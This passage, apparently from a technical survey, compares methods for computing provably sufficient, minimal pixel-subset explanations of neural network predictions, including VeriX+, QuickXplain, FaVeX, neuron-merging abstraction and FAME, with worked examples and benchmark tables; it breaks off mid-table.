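The same method can run on bundles of pixels instead of individual pixels. An image-segmentation program divides the picture into regions, and each region is treated as a bundle. When the search drops a bundle, each of its pixels may take any value independently of the others. The pixels in the remaining bundles therefore form a sufficient subset in the ordinary sense.

| | Digits, pixels | Digits, bundles | Clothing, pixels | Clothing, bundles |
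|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches finished within an hour | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time in seconds | 3,265 | 115 | 141 | 120 |
| Size relative to the smallest set of pixels, at most | 1.61 | 5.13 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Size relative to the smallest set of bundles, at most | – | 1.49 | – | 1.15 |

Bundles made the digit searches about 28 times faster, but the guarantee became much weaker, partly because the search never removes individual pixels from a bundle it has kept. Bassan and Katz propose looking inside bundles, but only to raise the lower bound, so their method is not coarse-to-fine.

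The missing stage would be simple to add. Sufficiency is monotone here, so greedy deletion could start from the pixels in the kept bundles and end with a minimal explanation made of pixels. It would skip queries for pixels in dropped bundles, although each remaining query would still have to cover a large region.

The figure of 5.13 probably overstates the surplus. A bundle that can change the label by itself adds only one pixel to the lower bound, even if every explanation needs thirty of its pixels. Some of the gap comes from this weak bound, and the experiment doesn't show how much. Bassan and Katz also give little evidence for their claim that bundles are easier to understand: a few selected images and no user study.

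### Ranking pixels by what they can do

VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett published in 2023, uses the ε rule and tests pixels one at a time. To decide the order, it sets each pixel to black or inverts its brightness and measures how much the network's confidence changes. These pixel changes can be far larger than ε, so the ranking doesn't quite match what the verifier checks.

Its successor, VeriX+, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted label's score when only one pixel changes, by up to ε. If the bound is high, changing that pixel alone can't lower the score much, so the search tries to drop it early. VeriX+ computes the bounds for all pixels in parallel by passing intervals through the network, much as in the toy example with three inputs.

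For one traffic-sign network, this ranking reduced the average explanation size from 569 to 356 of the 1,024 pixels. It made little difference on the digits, perhaps because the earlier explanations were already close to the minimum.

### Halving the list

A good ranking puts most removable features at the front, so the search can try to drop long runs of them together. Suppose there are 16 ranked features and only the last two have to stay. Testing them one by one takes 16 queries. The binary search in VeriX+ takes eight:

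| Query | Features it tries to drop | Still sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | yes |
| 2 | 9–16 | no |
| 3 | 9–12 | yes |
| 4 | 13–16 | no |
| 5 | 13–14 | yes |
| 6 | 15–16 | no |
| 7 | 15 | no, so 15 stays |
| 8 | 16 | no, so 16 stays |

Each query frees the batch being tested along with all previously dropped features. If the search can drop a whole batch, monotone sufficiency guarantees that it could also have dropped the batch's features one at a time. The binary search therefore returns the same explanation as the one-by-one search, provided the verifier gives a definite answer to every query.

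VeriX+ can instead use QuickXplain, an algorithm that Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts among constraints. When the first half of a list can be removed, QuickXplain splits the second half without testing it as a whole. In the example, QuickXplain skips queries 2, 4 and 6. It then tests features 15 and 16 separately, so it needs only five queries.

If QuickXplain can't drop the first half, it tests the whole second half next. It examines both halves in detail only if it can drop neither. This can lead to a different explanation from the one-by-one search. Suppose there are four features, and the label is safe whenever feature 2 is kept with either feature 1 or both features 3 and 4. The one-by-one search drops feature 1 first and must then keep the other three. QuickXplain can't drop {1, 2} but can drop {3, 4}, so it ends with {1, 2}.

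The savings depend on how many features have to stay:

| Search over 16 features | Queries if only the last two stay | Queries if all 16 stay |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | 16 | 16 |
| Binary search, Bassan and Katz | 5 | 42 |
| Binary search, VeriX+ | 8 | 23 |
| QuickXplain, VeriX+ | 5 | 30 |

Bassan and Katz use binary search to find the next feature that has to stay, then search again among the features after it. This is very efficient when the explanation is short, but takes several queries for each feature in a long one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that QuickXplain takes 2(m − 1) queries for m features in the worst case, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an earlier version of the VeriX+ paper.

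### Speed from batches, size from the ranking

Wu and colleagues ran VeriX+ on the first 100 test images of three collections: digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They left out images for which the explanation didn't need any pixels. Each pixel's value could change by up to 5% of the brightness range for the digits and 1% for the others. The networks were tiny. The 2024 version of the paper describes fully connected networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLU nodes each. The convolutional networks had a single layer of 20.

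The table gives average sizes in pixels and average times in seconds.

| Network | VeriX, one by one | VeriX+, binary search | VeriX+, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 (92 s) | 179.5 (28 s) | 179.0 (32 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 (439 s) | 100.8 (42 s) | 100.6 (47 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 (615 s) | 333.6 (150 s) | 333.4 (196 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 (1,898 s) | 355.8 (251 s) | 355.3 (330 s) |
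| Photographs, fully connected | 588.9 (438 s) | 465.8 (239 s) | 465.7 (317 s) |
| Photographs, convolutional | 664.8 (1,617 s) | 553.5 (371 s) | 552.8 (482 s) |

Binary search provides the speed, whereas QuickXplain took 13% to 33% longer on these networks and, with the new ranking, made explanations less than one pixel smaller on average. It helped more with the old ranking, reducing the explanations for the convolutional traffic-sign network from 569 to 506 pixels. QuickXplain seems worth the extra time mainly when the ranking is poor.

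The speed comes only partly from making fewer queries. In a separate comparison on the convolutional photograph network, QuickXplain averaged 985 queries per image, barely fewer than the 1,024 of a one-by-one search, but took less than half as long with the same ranking. One likely reason is that many of the failed queries freed large batches of features, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

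The results are hard to compare with those of Bassan and Katz, who report explanation sizes relative to the minimum and as shares of the image. Their digit network had twice as many ReLU nodes. They also let dropped pixels take any value, so each proof covered far more inputs, which probably accounts for much of the difference in running time.

Wu and colleagues also explained two transformers, one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway and one that classifies film reviews. For the reviews, binary search reduced the average time from 161 to 37 seconds, and the explanations contained 15 tokens on average, excluding those with 50 or more. The proofs cover only small shifts in the numbers that represent each word, and these shifts may be too small to turn it into any other real word.

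Under the ε rule, explanations for the fully connected digit network averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Rabin and colleagues found no such gap in their networks for code. The difference probably arises because a proof under the ε rule depends on how easily small changes can flip the label. Training the digit network on manipulated images, which makes it more resistant to such changes, reduced the average for correct predictions to 128 pixels.

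### Running queries in parallel

Several processors can test different batches at the same time. With three processors, a search over the 16 ranked features could test dropping the first 4, the first 8 and the first 12. All three tests succeed, so the next round tests dropping the first 13, the first 14 and the first 15. Only the last test fails, which shows that feature 15 has to stay. A third round tests feature 16. The search makes seven queries, but the total wait is the sum of the slowest query times in the three rounds.

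Izza and colleagues developed parallel techniques for explanations under the ε rule in 2024. Wu and colleagues, who developed VeriX+, suggest adding these techniques to it, but so far they have compared it only with the Dichotomic search from Izza's group. That search restarts from the beginning of the list whenever it finds a feature that has to stay. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, it made 4,040 queries per image, about eight for each pixel in the explanation, and took 1,673 seconds on average. VeriX+ with QuickXplain made 559 queries and took 251 seconds. Some of the gap comes from the Dichotomic search using an older feature ranking, and its explanations had 479 pixels compared with 275 for VeriX+. The comparison doesn't measure what parallel processing would add.

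### Reusing the verifier's work

Batching uses the verifier as a black box, so the same search can run with different verifiers. *FAME (2026)*, for example, describes the VeriX+ binary search with an interchangeable verifier. But consecutive queries often differ by only one feature, so a search that starts each proof from scratch repeats much of the work from the previous proof.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that avoids some of this repetition. When the verifier has to split ReLU nodes into their two modes, FaVeX stores the splits and can start the next query from them. It also looks for a counterexample near the most promising input from the previous query, varying only the newly freed features. This resembles Bassan and Katz's shortcut, but it uses a quick numerical search before attempting a full proof.

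FaVeX starts with binary search and switches to testing features one by one as soon as a test of a single feature fails. By then, long runs of removable features are rare, so further batch tests would mostly waste queries. Batch tests also get only a tenth of the usual time limit.

On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU nodes, one-by-one testing took an average of 518 seconds, binary search took 345 and FaVeX took 26. With 100 ReLU nodes, the average times were 688, 477 and 30 seconds, making FaVeX about 16 times faster than binary search. All three searches used the same verifier and ranking, and their explanations had the same average size.

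Another problem is that the verifier can run out of time on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues tested a digit network with about 230,000 ReLU nodes, allowing 60 seconds per query. The ordinary search took about four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average. It found no counterexample for any of the pixels it kept, and they all stayed in the explanation because the verifier timed out.

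They therefore propose a definition that separates pixels with a counterexample from undecided ones. In later queries, the undecided pixels may vary along with the removable ones, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, this produced explanations of 457 pixels in 74 minutes, with counterexamples for 207 of those pixels.

The 457 pixels together are provably sufficient, but the 207 may not all be indispensable. A counterexample may depend on changes to undecided pixels, and the pixel being tested might be removable if those stayed fixed. De Palma and colleagues give a small example of this, in which the ordinary search drops a feature that the new search classifies as decisive.

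On larger networks, binary search was slower than one-by-one testing in three of four comparisons, because the explanations were so large that most batches contained a pixel that had to stay. FaVeX was faster than both in all four, but it still took more than an hour per image on the largest networks. De Palma and colleagues averaged these results over only three images per collection and used networks specially trained to be easier to verify. Wu and colleagues state that VeriX+ does not yet scale to large contemporary models, including language models.

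## Proving removals on a simplified network first

Testing features in batches reduces the number of proofs, but each proof still has to cover the whole network. Bassan and colleagues make each proof easier by first testing the removal on a much smaller abstract network, and they move to a larger one only if the result is inconclusive. This simplifies the network but not the features, which remain single pixels throughout.

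### Merging neurons

The method looks for neurons that behave almost alike on every input a query covers. Sigmoid neurons, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, are good candidates because many of them stay close to 1 whatever values the dropped pixels take.

Suppose two such neurons output between 0.98 and 1 on every permitted input, and a neuron in the next layer adds them up with weights 3 and −2. The first contributes between 2.94 and 3, the second between −2 and −1.96, and the two together between 0.94 and 1.04. The abstract network leaves both neurons out and adds the interval from 0.94 to 1.04 to the next neuron's constant term. In general, if B is the set of merged neurons, I_B the intervals of their outputs, W_B their weights into the next layer and b that layer's constant terms, the new constant terms are

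b′ = b + W_B · I_B

The construction comes from earlier work by Ladner and Althoff. Some constant terms in the abstract network are intervals, so it gives each label an interval of scores that always contains the original network's score.

The interval doesn't capture how the merged neurons' outputs vary together. If the two neurons above always have the same output h, their true contribution is 3h − 2h = h, which lies between 0.98 and 1. The interval from 0.94 to 1.04 also covers cases where one neuron's output is at its highest while the other's is at its lowest. So merging can widen the output ranges, although it makes proofs faster.

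### Why sufficiency carries over and minimality does not

Let f_t(z) be the original network's score for the predicted label on an input z, and f_r(z) its score for a rival label. The abstract network gives a lower limit l_t(z) for the first and an upper limit u_r(z) for the second. A subset S is sufficient for the abstract network if l_t(z) ≥ u_r(z) for every rival and every permitted z that agrees with x on S. It follows that

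f_t(z) ≥ l_t(z) ≥ u_r(z) ≥ f_r(z)

The first and last steps hold because the intervals contain the original scores. No other label can score higher than the predicted label on the original network either, so S is sufficient there too.

A failed test is less informative. It means the intervals overlap, either because the label really can change or because merging made them too wide. A subset that is minimal for the abstract network may therefore contain features that the original network doesn't need.

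If a subset is sufficient for both networks and minimal for the original, it is also minimal for the abstract network. This is because any smaller subset that was sufficient for the abstract network would also be sufficient for the original.

### The toy network again

The toy network with input (0, 1, 1) shows both effects. It has three hidden neurons and gives the first label a score of 15 and the second a score of 46. When features 2 and 3 stay at 1 and feature 1 varies from 0 to 1, the values of the first two hidden neurons stay between 3 and 5, and the value of the third stays between 6 and 7.

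Bassan and colleagues merge all three neurons into one with the common range 3 to 7. The weights into the first label's score add up to 4, so that score lies between 12 and 28. The weights into the second label's score add up to 7, and its constant term is 10, so that score lies between 31 and 59. The ranges are wider than on the original network but still don't overlap, which proves that features 2 and 3 are sufficient.

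If only feature 3 stays fixed, the merged neuron ranges from 1 to 7. The first score then lies between 4 and 28 and the second between 17 and 59, so the test fails. A search that used only this abstract network would keep both features.

The problem comes from the third hidden neuron, which has a weight of 5 in the second label's score. It never falls below 5 while feature 3 is fixed, but merging it with the others lowers its minimum to 1. The refined network merges only the first two neurons, which range from 1 to 5, so the third keeps its range of 5 to 7. The lowest possible score for the second label is now 2 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 10 = 37, which exceeds the highest possible score for the first, 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. Feature 3 alone is therefore sufficient for both the refined network and the original.

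| Features held fixed | Network | First label | Second label | Proved sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Original | 15–22 | 46–55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | All three neurons merged | 12–28 | 31–59 | yes |
| 3 | All three neurons merged | 4–28 | 17–59 | no |
| 3 | First two neurons merged | 8–22 | 37–55 | yes |

The toy example gives the merged neurons a common range and adds their weights. This is safe here because all the weights are positive, but it can produce too narrow a range when the weights have different signs. For the two sigmoid neurons above, it would give a weight of 3 − 2 = 1 and a contribution between 0.98 and 1, which is too narrow unless both neurons always have the same output. The actual method avoids this by computing each neuron's contribution separately, as in the formula.

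### Test, check, split

The full search is greedy deletion with a loop inside each removal:

1. Take the next feature, starting with those that seem to affect the label least, and let it vary along with the features already dropped.
2. Merge neurons for this set of inputs until about 10% remain, and run the verifier. If the test succeeds, drop the feature permanently.
3. If the test fails, take an input for which the abstract intervals overlap and run the original network on it. If the label changes, the counterexample is real and the feature stays.
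4. If the label does not change, the counterexample is spurious. Split some of the merged neurons, so that the network has 20% of the original neurons, and run the verifier again. Continue in steps of ten percentage points, up to the original network if necessary.

Step 3 takes one model query and can avoid the need for a series of proofs on larger and larger networks. In step 4, the search must only undo earlier merges. If it merged different neurons instead, some intervals could become wider, and a subset that passed on the smaller network might fail on the larger one.

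Because later removals are harder to prove, the search starts the next feature at the network size that last worked, not at 10%.

Bassan and colleagues prove that this search ends with the same explanation as greedy deletion on the original network, provided both try the inputs in the same order. That explanation is minimal as long as the verifier can settle every query on the full network. Abstraction saves time, and it makes the explanation smaller only when a time limit stops the searches early.

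### How much time it saves

The experiments used larger networks than those in the VeriX+ tests. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons each, and the networks for photographs and traffic signs each had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The allowed changes were 1% of the brightness range for digits and traffic signs, but only 0.1% for photographs, because the photograph network was not very robust. For colour images, the search kept or dropped a pixel's three colour values together.

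| | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, original network only | 207.8 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Mean time, with abstraction | 122.0 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit in a separate comparison | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Pixels left at the limit, original network only | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Pixels left at the limit, with abstraction | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

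Abstraction reduced the mean time per explanation by 41% for digits, 36% for photographs and 56% for traffic signs. Traffic-sign explanations still took nearly three hours on average, down from six and a half hours on the original network.

The time per query helps explain why traffic signs benefited most. A query on the traffic-sign network took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%, so each removal proved on the smallest network saved a lot of time. For digits, the times were 0.08 and 0.25 seconds. For photographs, the time rose from 0.35 seconds with 10% of the neurons to 0.90 seconds with 50% and then hardly changed, so the larger abstract networks saved almost no time.

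Bassan and colleagues also ran the search with the abstract network fixed at one size, under the same time limits. The table gives the average number of pixels left.

| Share of neurons kept | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 507.3 | 850.6 |
| 20% | 420.6 | 806.4 |
| 30% | 340.0 | 687.1 |
| 50% | 285.5 | 346.3 |
| 70% | 325.6 | 311.5 |
| 90% | 372.7 | 310.6 |
| Growing as needed | 204.4 | 308.2 |

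Checks on a very small network are quick, but they fail to prove many removals. Larger networks allow more removals to be proved, but the checks run out of time. For digits, the best fixed size was 50% of the neurons, and letting the network grow as needed reduced the explanation by a further 81 pixels. For photographs, growing the network was barely better than keeping a fixed 70% or 90% of the neurons.

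### When abstraction helps less

With a time limit, abstraction reduced the size of explanations more for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks. The reduction was 46% to 54% for sigmoid networks, while for ReLU networks it was 14% for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 31% for photographs. Much of this difference may be because saturated sigmoid neurons are easy to replace with a narrow interval, although some of the time limits also differed.

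Bassan and colleagues expect larger benefits in larger models with more nonlinear neurons. Their comparison of three photograph networks doesn't show this trend. Abstraction saved 29% of the time on the small network, 25% on the medium one and 29% on the large one.

On a network that classifies medical text for safety, the average time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds, and the explanations were the same size. That network has few nonlinear neurons, so there was little to simplify. For an aircraft-taxiing network, the reported time was 35.7 seconds per explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in the original VeriX paper. The two studies used different verifiers, so the gap can't be attributed to abstraction alone.

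The size of an explanation also depends on choices unrelated to abstraction. For digits, allowing each pixel to change by 0.7% of the brightness range gave explanations of 59 pixels on average, while 1.2% gave 219. At 1%, the average was 153 pixels when the search tried the least sensitive pixels first and 231 when it went through the image in order.

A user can also stop the search early, because the remaining pixels are provably sufficient at every stage. Bassan and colleagues suggest that the sequence of shrinking explanations gives insight into the prediction. In one traffic-sign image, for example, the search on the 10% network could drop the red ring around the sign, so the ring seems unimportant for that prediction. A pixel that remains until a later stage may matter more to the label, or it may only be harder to prove irrelevant.

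On average, 93% of a traffic-sign explanation lay inside the area that people had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors, a method that tests sufficiency by sampling. Anchors is much faster, but most of its explanations were not sufficient under the ε rule.

### FAME replaces the network with linear bounds

Neuron merging still tests one feature at a time, so the result depends on the order of testing. *FAME*, published in March 2026, presents a method that can free many features at once without a fixed order. First, abstract pruning uses a simplified model to remove as many features as possible. Exact refinement then checks the remaining features with more precise tools.

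The simplified model consists of linear bounds. A ReLU node that can receive both positive and negative values has a bend at zero, but two straight lines can enclose its output over the permitted range. An existing method called CROWN combines such lines through all the layers. For each rival label r, it produces a linear formula that is never less than the rival's lead over the predicted label t:

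f_r(z) − f_t(z) ≤ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

The sum runs over all features i, and the bound holds for every input z in the permitted region. If the right-hand side is at most 0, the rival class's score can't exceed the predicted class's score.

Let b be the value of the formula at the actual input x. The bound then becomes

f_r(z) − f_t(z) ≤ b + Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ)

Each term shows how far changing one feature can raise the bound. Let cᵢ be its largest possible value. If feature i can move by ε in both directions, cᵢ = |wᵢ|ε. A feature that stays fixed contributes 0, so for a set A of freed features

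f_r(z) − f_t(z) ≤ b + Σ_{i∈A} cᵢ

This is the batch certificate. If the right-hand side is at most 0 for every rival, the search can free every feature in A, and the remaining features are sufficient.

For example, suppose there is one rival, b is −5, and three features have contributions of 2, 2 and 3. Freeing them individually gives −3, −3 and −2, so each one is safe to free alone. Freeing the first two together gives −1, which is also safe. Freeing all three gives 2, so the certificate fails. Three successful individual tests therefore don't justify freeing all three features. (Either of the first two together with the third gives exactly 0. FAME accepts this, although it leaves room for a tie.)

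The result of 2 only means that these linear bounds are not tight enough to rule out a label change. It doesn't prove that the label can change, because the true lead may be well below the bound.

### The knapsack problem

Once the contributions are known, testing any set of features only takes addition. The search can therefore look for the largest set that passes. This search is a form of the knapsack problem in which each feature has weight cᵢ, the capacity is −b, and the aim is to pack as many features as possible.

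With one rival, packing the features from lightest to heaviest solves the problem. In the example, the capacity is 5, so the first two features fit, with a total weight of 4, but the third does not. With several rivals, each feature has a different weight for each rival, and each rival has its own capacity. A set must stay within all the capacities, so finding the largest such set is NP-hard.

FAME therefore uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it computes what share of each rival's capacity the feature would use, and notes the largest share. It then packs the feature for which this largest share is smallest. *FAME* gives an example with two rivals, whose capacities are 10 and 20:

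| Feature | Weight for rival 1 | Weight for rival 2 | Largest share of a capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule packs feature 3 and then feature 1, which together use 5 of the first capacity and 11 of the second. Adding feature 2 would raise the first total to 12, so it stays fixed.

In a single round, the greedy rule was roughly 9 to 13 times faster than an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about nine pixels larger on average. Over several rounds, its explanations for digits were even slightly smaller than the solver's, because the largest set in one round isn't always the best start for the next.

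### Shrinking the region

Linear bounds become looser as more features vary. If the bounds allow every pixel to change, b may be above 0 for some rival before the search has freed any pixels, in which case the search can't use the certificate to free any.

FAME avoids this by computing the bounds for a smaller region, in which at most m features may differ from the actual input. The bounds are valid for any set of up to m features. They can be much tighter, because a neuron in the first layer can shift only as far as its m most influential pixels can move it. But a small m also limits how many pixels the search can free in that round.

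The search tries every m from 1 up to the number of remaining pixels and keeps the largest set that passes. The next round must then cover the region of images in which those freed pixels and any m others may change. If the search has freed 300 pixels and m is 20, this region is far smaller than one in which any 320 pixels may change, so the new bounds are tighter and may free pixels that failed before.

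When a round frees no features, the search tests the remaining ones one by one, still with linear bounds. *FAME* calls the result an abstract minimal explanation. It is provably sufficient for the original network, but a more precise verifier might remove more features.

### Measuring the gap

The second phase begins with a quick search for counterexamples. It frees one of the remaining features along with all those already freed and shifts them in the direction most likely to change the label. If the label changes, that feature has to stay in the explanation. Freeing more features later can't reverse this, so the search can run these tests in parallel and keep every feature whose test changes the label.

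The features that no attack settles form the candidate set. VeriX+ then checks each candidate with an exact verifier and removes those it can. The number removed measures the gap between the abstract explanation and a minimal one.

| Network | After abstract pruning | Candidate set | After VeriX+ | Pixels removed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 225.14 | 44.21 | 224.41 | 0.73 |
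| Digits, convolutional | 122.09 | 104.09 | 113.53 | 8.56 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 332.74 | 11.93 | 332.66 | 0.08 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 322.42 | 219.57 | 322.42 | 0.00 |

*FAME* reports an average distance to minimality of 44.21 and 104.09 pixels for the two digit networks. These figures are the sizes of the candidate sets, so they are upper limits on how many more pixels the search could remove. The actual reductions were less than one pixel for the first network and about nine for the second. For these small networks, linear bounds were therefore enough to remove nearly every pixel that the exact verifier could remove from the same starting point.

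A small gap to one minimal explanation doesn't rule out a much smaller explanation elsewhere.

### FAME and VeriX+ compared

The experiments used the same small networks as the VeriX+ tests and the same limits on how far pixels could change. The table gives the average number of pixels and average time per explanation. The FAME columns show results for the greedy rule.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
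|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 (13.9 s) | 448.4 (0.4 s) | 225.1 (8.8 s) | 224.4 (13.7 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 (56.7 s) | 190.3 (0.5 s) | 122.1 (5.6 s) | 113.5 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 (56.2 s) | 243.2 (1.0 s) | 332.7 (5.3 s) | 332.7 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 (185.0 s) | 379.3 (1.4 s) | 322.4 (7.4 s) | 322.4 (138.1 s) |

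Abstract pruning was much faster than VeriX+ on three of the four networks, and 25 times as fast on the convolutional traffic-sign network. Running the exact phase as well removes most of this advantage. The full process took 138 seconds on the traffic-sign network, compared with 185 for VeriX+ alone, and saved almost no time on the fully connected digit network.

FAME's explanations were smaller than VeriX+'s on three networks, even before the exact phase. This is possible because the two methods remove pixels in different orders. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, however, FAME's final explanations were 19 pixels larger, so the paper's claim that FAME consistently improves size is too strong.

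The same network's explanations averaged 243 pixels after one round and 333 after repeated rounds, although further rounds can only free more pixels, which makes explanations smaller. The averages may come from different sets of images, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The VeriX+ figures also differ from those that Wu and colleagues published for the same networks. For the fully connected digit network, for example, they reported an average of about 180 pixels, compared with about 280 in this table. Comparing results within this table is therefore safer than comparing them across the two studies.

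### A residual network

*FAME* also reports results for ResNet-2B, a residual network for CIFAR-10 photographs with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. In a residual network, shortcuts carry values past some layers. ResNet-2B was trained on manipulated images to make it more robust. When each pixel could change by 2/255 of the brightness range, VeriX+ with an exact verifier consistently ran out of time or memory.

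In one round, FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the first linear bounds were too loose. Repeated rounds on smaller regions raised the average to 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Solving the knapsack problem exactly freed just one more pixel on average, so improving that step would hardly help. *FAME* attributes the remaining gap mainly to loose bounds in deep networks and proposes a tighter version of CROWN.

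The paper then gives an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full process, which adds the final one-by-one tests. These tests can't make freed pixels fixed again, so the two averages probably cover different images, though the paper doesn't state this. Depending on which average is used, the explanations contain about 548 or 783 pixels, which is 54% or 76% of the image.

No exact explanation is available for this network, so nobody knows how many of those pixels are needed. The result shows that linear bounds can produce provably sufficient subsets where the exact verifier fails, but subsets this large do little to explain why the network predicted its label.

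## Whether a coarse start misses smaller explanations

A coarse search drops large parts of the input without testing the smaller pieces within them, and one of those parts may contain a smaller explanation than the one the search returns. Pevný and colleagues accept what they call a minor penalty in exchange for much faster searches. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) put completeness before efficiency. They search all candidate subsets and show that this is feasible for inputs with a moderate number of features.

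### A two-stage result is still minimal

If sufficiency is monotone and the search finishes by deleting single features, a coarse start can't leave removable features in the explanation. Let K be the set of all features in the groups that the coarse stage kept, and suppose K is sufficient. Greedy deletion then tries deleting each feature in K in turn, leaving a set R.

For each feature j in R, the search tried to remove j from a set C that contained all of R, and C without j was not sufficient. R without j is a subset of C without j, so it is not sufficient either. Removing any single feature from R therefore makes it insufficient, which means R is minimal under monotone sufficiency.

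The proof doesn't depend on how the coarse stage chose K. Even a random choice would do, as long as K is sufficient.

The search can find a minimal explanation only if it lies entirely inside K, the set of features the coarse start keeps. It can reach any such explanation M by trying the features outside M first, since it can drop them all and must then keep every feature of M. The coarse start therefore rules out the minimum only if it drops at least one feature from every minimum explanation.

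### It may be far from the minimum

Suppose an input has nine features in three groups: A = {a1, a2, a3}, B = {b1, b2, b3} and C = {c1, c2, c3}. The only minimal explanations are {a1, a2, a3} and {b1, c1}. Group A is sufficient alone, while B and C are sufficient only together. A is therefore the smallest sufficient choice of groups, whether the search counts groups (one against two) or features (three against six). The second stage can't drop any feature from A, so the search returns three features, even though {b1, c1} is a sufficient explanation with only two.

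The gap grows with the size of the groups. If A had 100 features and the label needed all of them, the search would end with 100 features instead of two.

Coarse searches tend to find evidence that is all in one place, even when a few scattered features would be enough to keep the label. The version of ReX that Chockler and colleagues tested on images had this bias because, each time it divided the image, it continued only with the smallest combination of rectangles that kept the label.

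Counting groups can mislead a search even when the explanations are not scattered. An example is the function "x1 or (x2 and x3)" from *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), with all three features equal to 1. If x2 and x3 form one group and x1 another, either group is sufficient alone, so counting groups doesn't show that x1 is the smaller explanation. Bassan and Katz count the features in each bundle when they bound the size of the smallest bundle explanation. Counting features would identify the smaller explanation in this example, but it would not solve the problem in the nine-feature case.

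Predictions often have several alternative explanations, at least for video. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, looked for sufficient sets of frames that share no frames. In short clips of people handling objects, the video model V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 such sets per clip. A coarse search that finds one of them may not find the smallest.

### When sufficiency is not monotone

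Suppose {x1, x2, x3} and {x1} are sufficient under masking, but no other subset is. Greedy deletion stops at all three features because removing any one of them leaves an insufficient pair, so it never reaches {x1}. The proof above fails here because a feature that has to stay in the larger set C may be removable from the smaller set R.

A coarse start can then find a smaller explanation than a search over single features. If x2 and x3 form a group, the search drops both at once and is left with {x1}. If x1 and x2 form the group instead, the search can drop neither the group nor x3, because neither {x3} nor {x1, x2} is sufficient.

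There is some evidence that adding frames to a sufficient set can reduce a real network's confidence. Wijayasingha compared the first sufficient set of frames found in each clip with the full clip. For MC3-18, a small action-recognition network, the predicted label's probability was about 41% higher on average with only those frames than with the full clip, so the other frames had been lowering it.

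If sufficiency is not monotone, confirming that a set of r features is minimal requires testing all 2ʳ − 1 of its proper subsets. That takes 1,023 queries for 10 features and more than a million for 20.

### When the verifier cannot decide

If the verifier returns "unknown" for a feature, the search keeps that feature, so the explanation stays sufficient. But proving minimality requires showing that the explanation would be insufficient without the feature, and "unknown" doesn't show this. *FAME* therefore describes minimality as "relative to the verifier".

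The search can limit this uncertainty by recording why it kept each feature. If the verifier found a counterexample for C without j, that input agrees with the actual one on every feature of R except j, so no sufficient subset of R can leave out j. Suppose R has 50 features, and the verifier found counterexamples for 42 and left the other eight undecided. Every sufficient subset of R then contains those 42, so at most eight features are surplus. This argument fails if the undecided features may vary in later queries, as in the variant by De Palma and colleagues.

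An "unknown" result from the verifier usually does less harm for a whole group than for a single feature. Freeing 100 features at once is harder to verify than freeing one, so the search may keep a group it can't prove unnecessary and still remove most of its features later. If the search never looks inside the groups it keeps, as with Bassan and Katz's bundles, the unneeded features stay in the explanation. An undecided group can also change which explanation the search finds, because keeping it may let the search drop another group that contained a smaller explanation.

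### True minimum explanations on small networks

Measuring how much larger minimal explanations are than minimum ones requires networks small enough for an exact search. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons, on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. For every record, they computed a minimal explanation by greedy deletion and tried to compute a minimum one, letting dropped features take any value.

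Their exact search uses counterexamples to narrow down the candidates:

1. Keep a list of feature sets, each of which must share at least one feature with any explanation. The list starts empty.
2. Choose the smallest set of features that includes a member of every set on the list.
3. Ask the solver whether this choice is sufficient. If it is, it is a minimum explanation, because no smaller set covers the list.
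4. Otherwise, take the solver's counterexample, add the set of features it changed to the list, and return to step 2.

On the nine-feature input, the search might proceed like this:

| Features held fixed | Sufficient? | Features changed in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | a1, b1 |
| a1 | no | a2, b1 |
| b1 | no | a1, c1 |
| b1, c1 | yes | – |

No single feature covers all three sets in the last column, so the minimum is two features. The last choice was lucky, since {a1, a2} also covers the list but isn't sufficient. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features.

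The exact search finished for nine of the 12 datasets within the limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset. The table gives average explanation sizes and average times with the faster of two types of solver.

| Dataset (features) | Minimal | Minimum | Surplus | Time, minimal | Time, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
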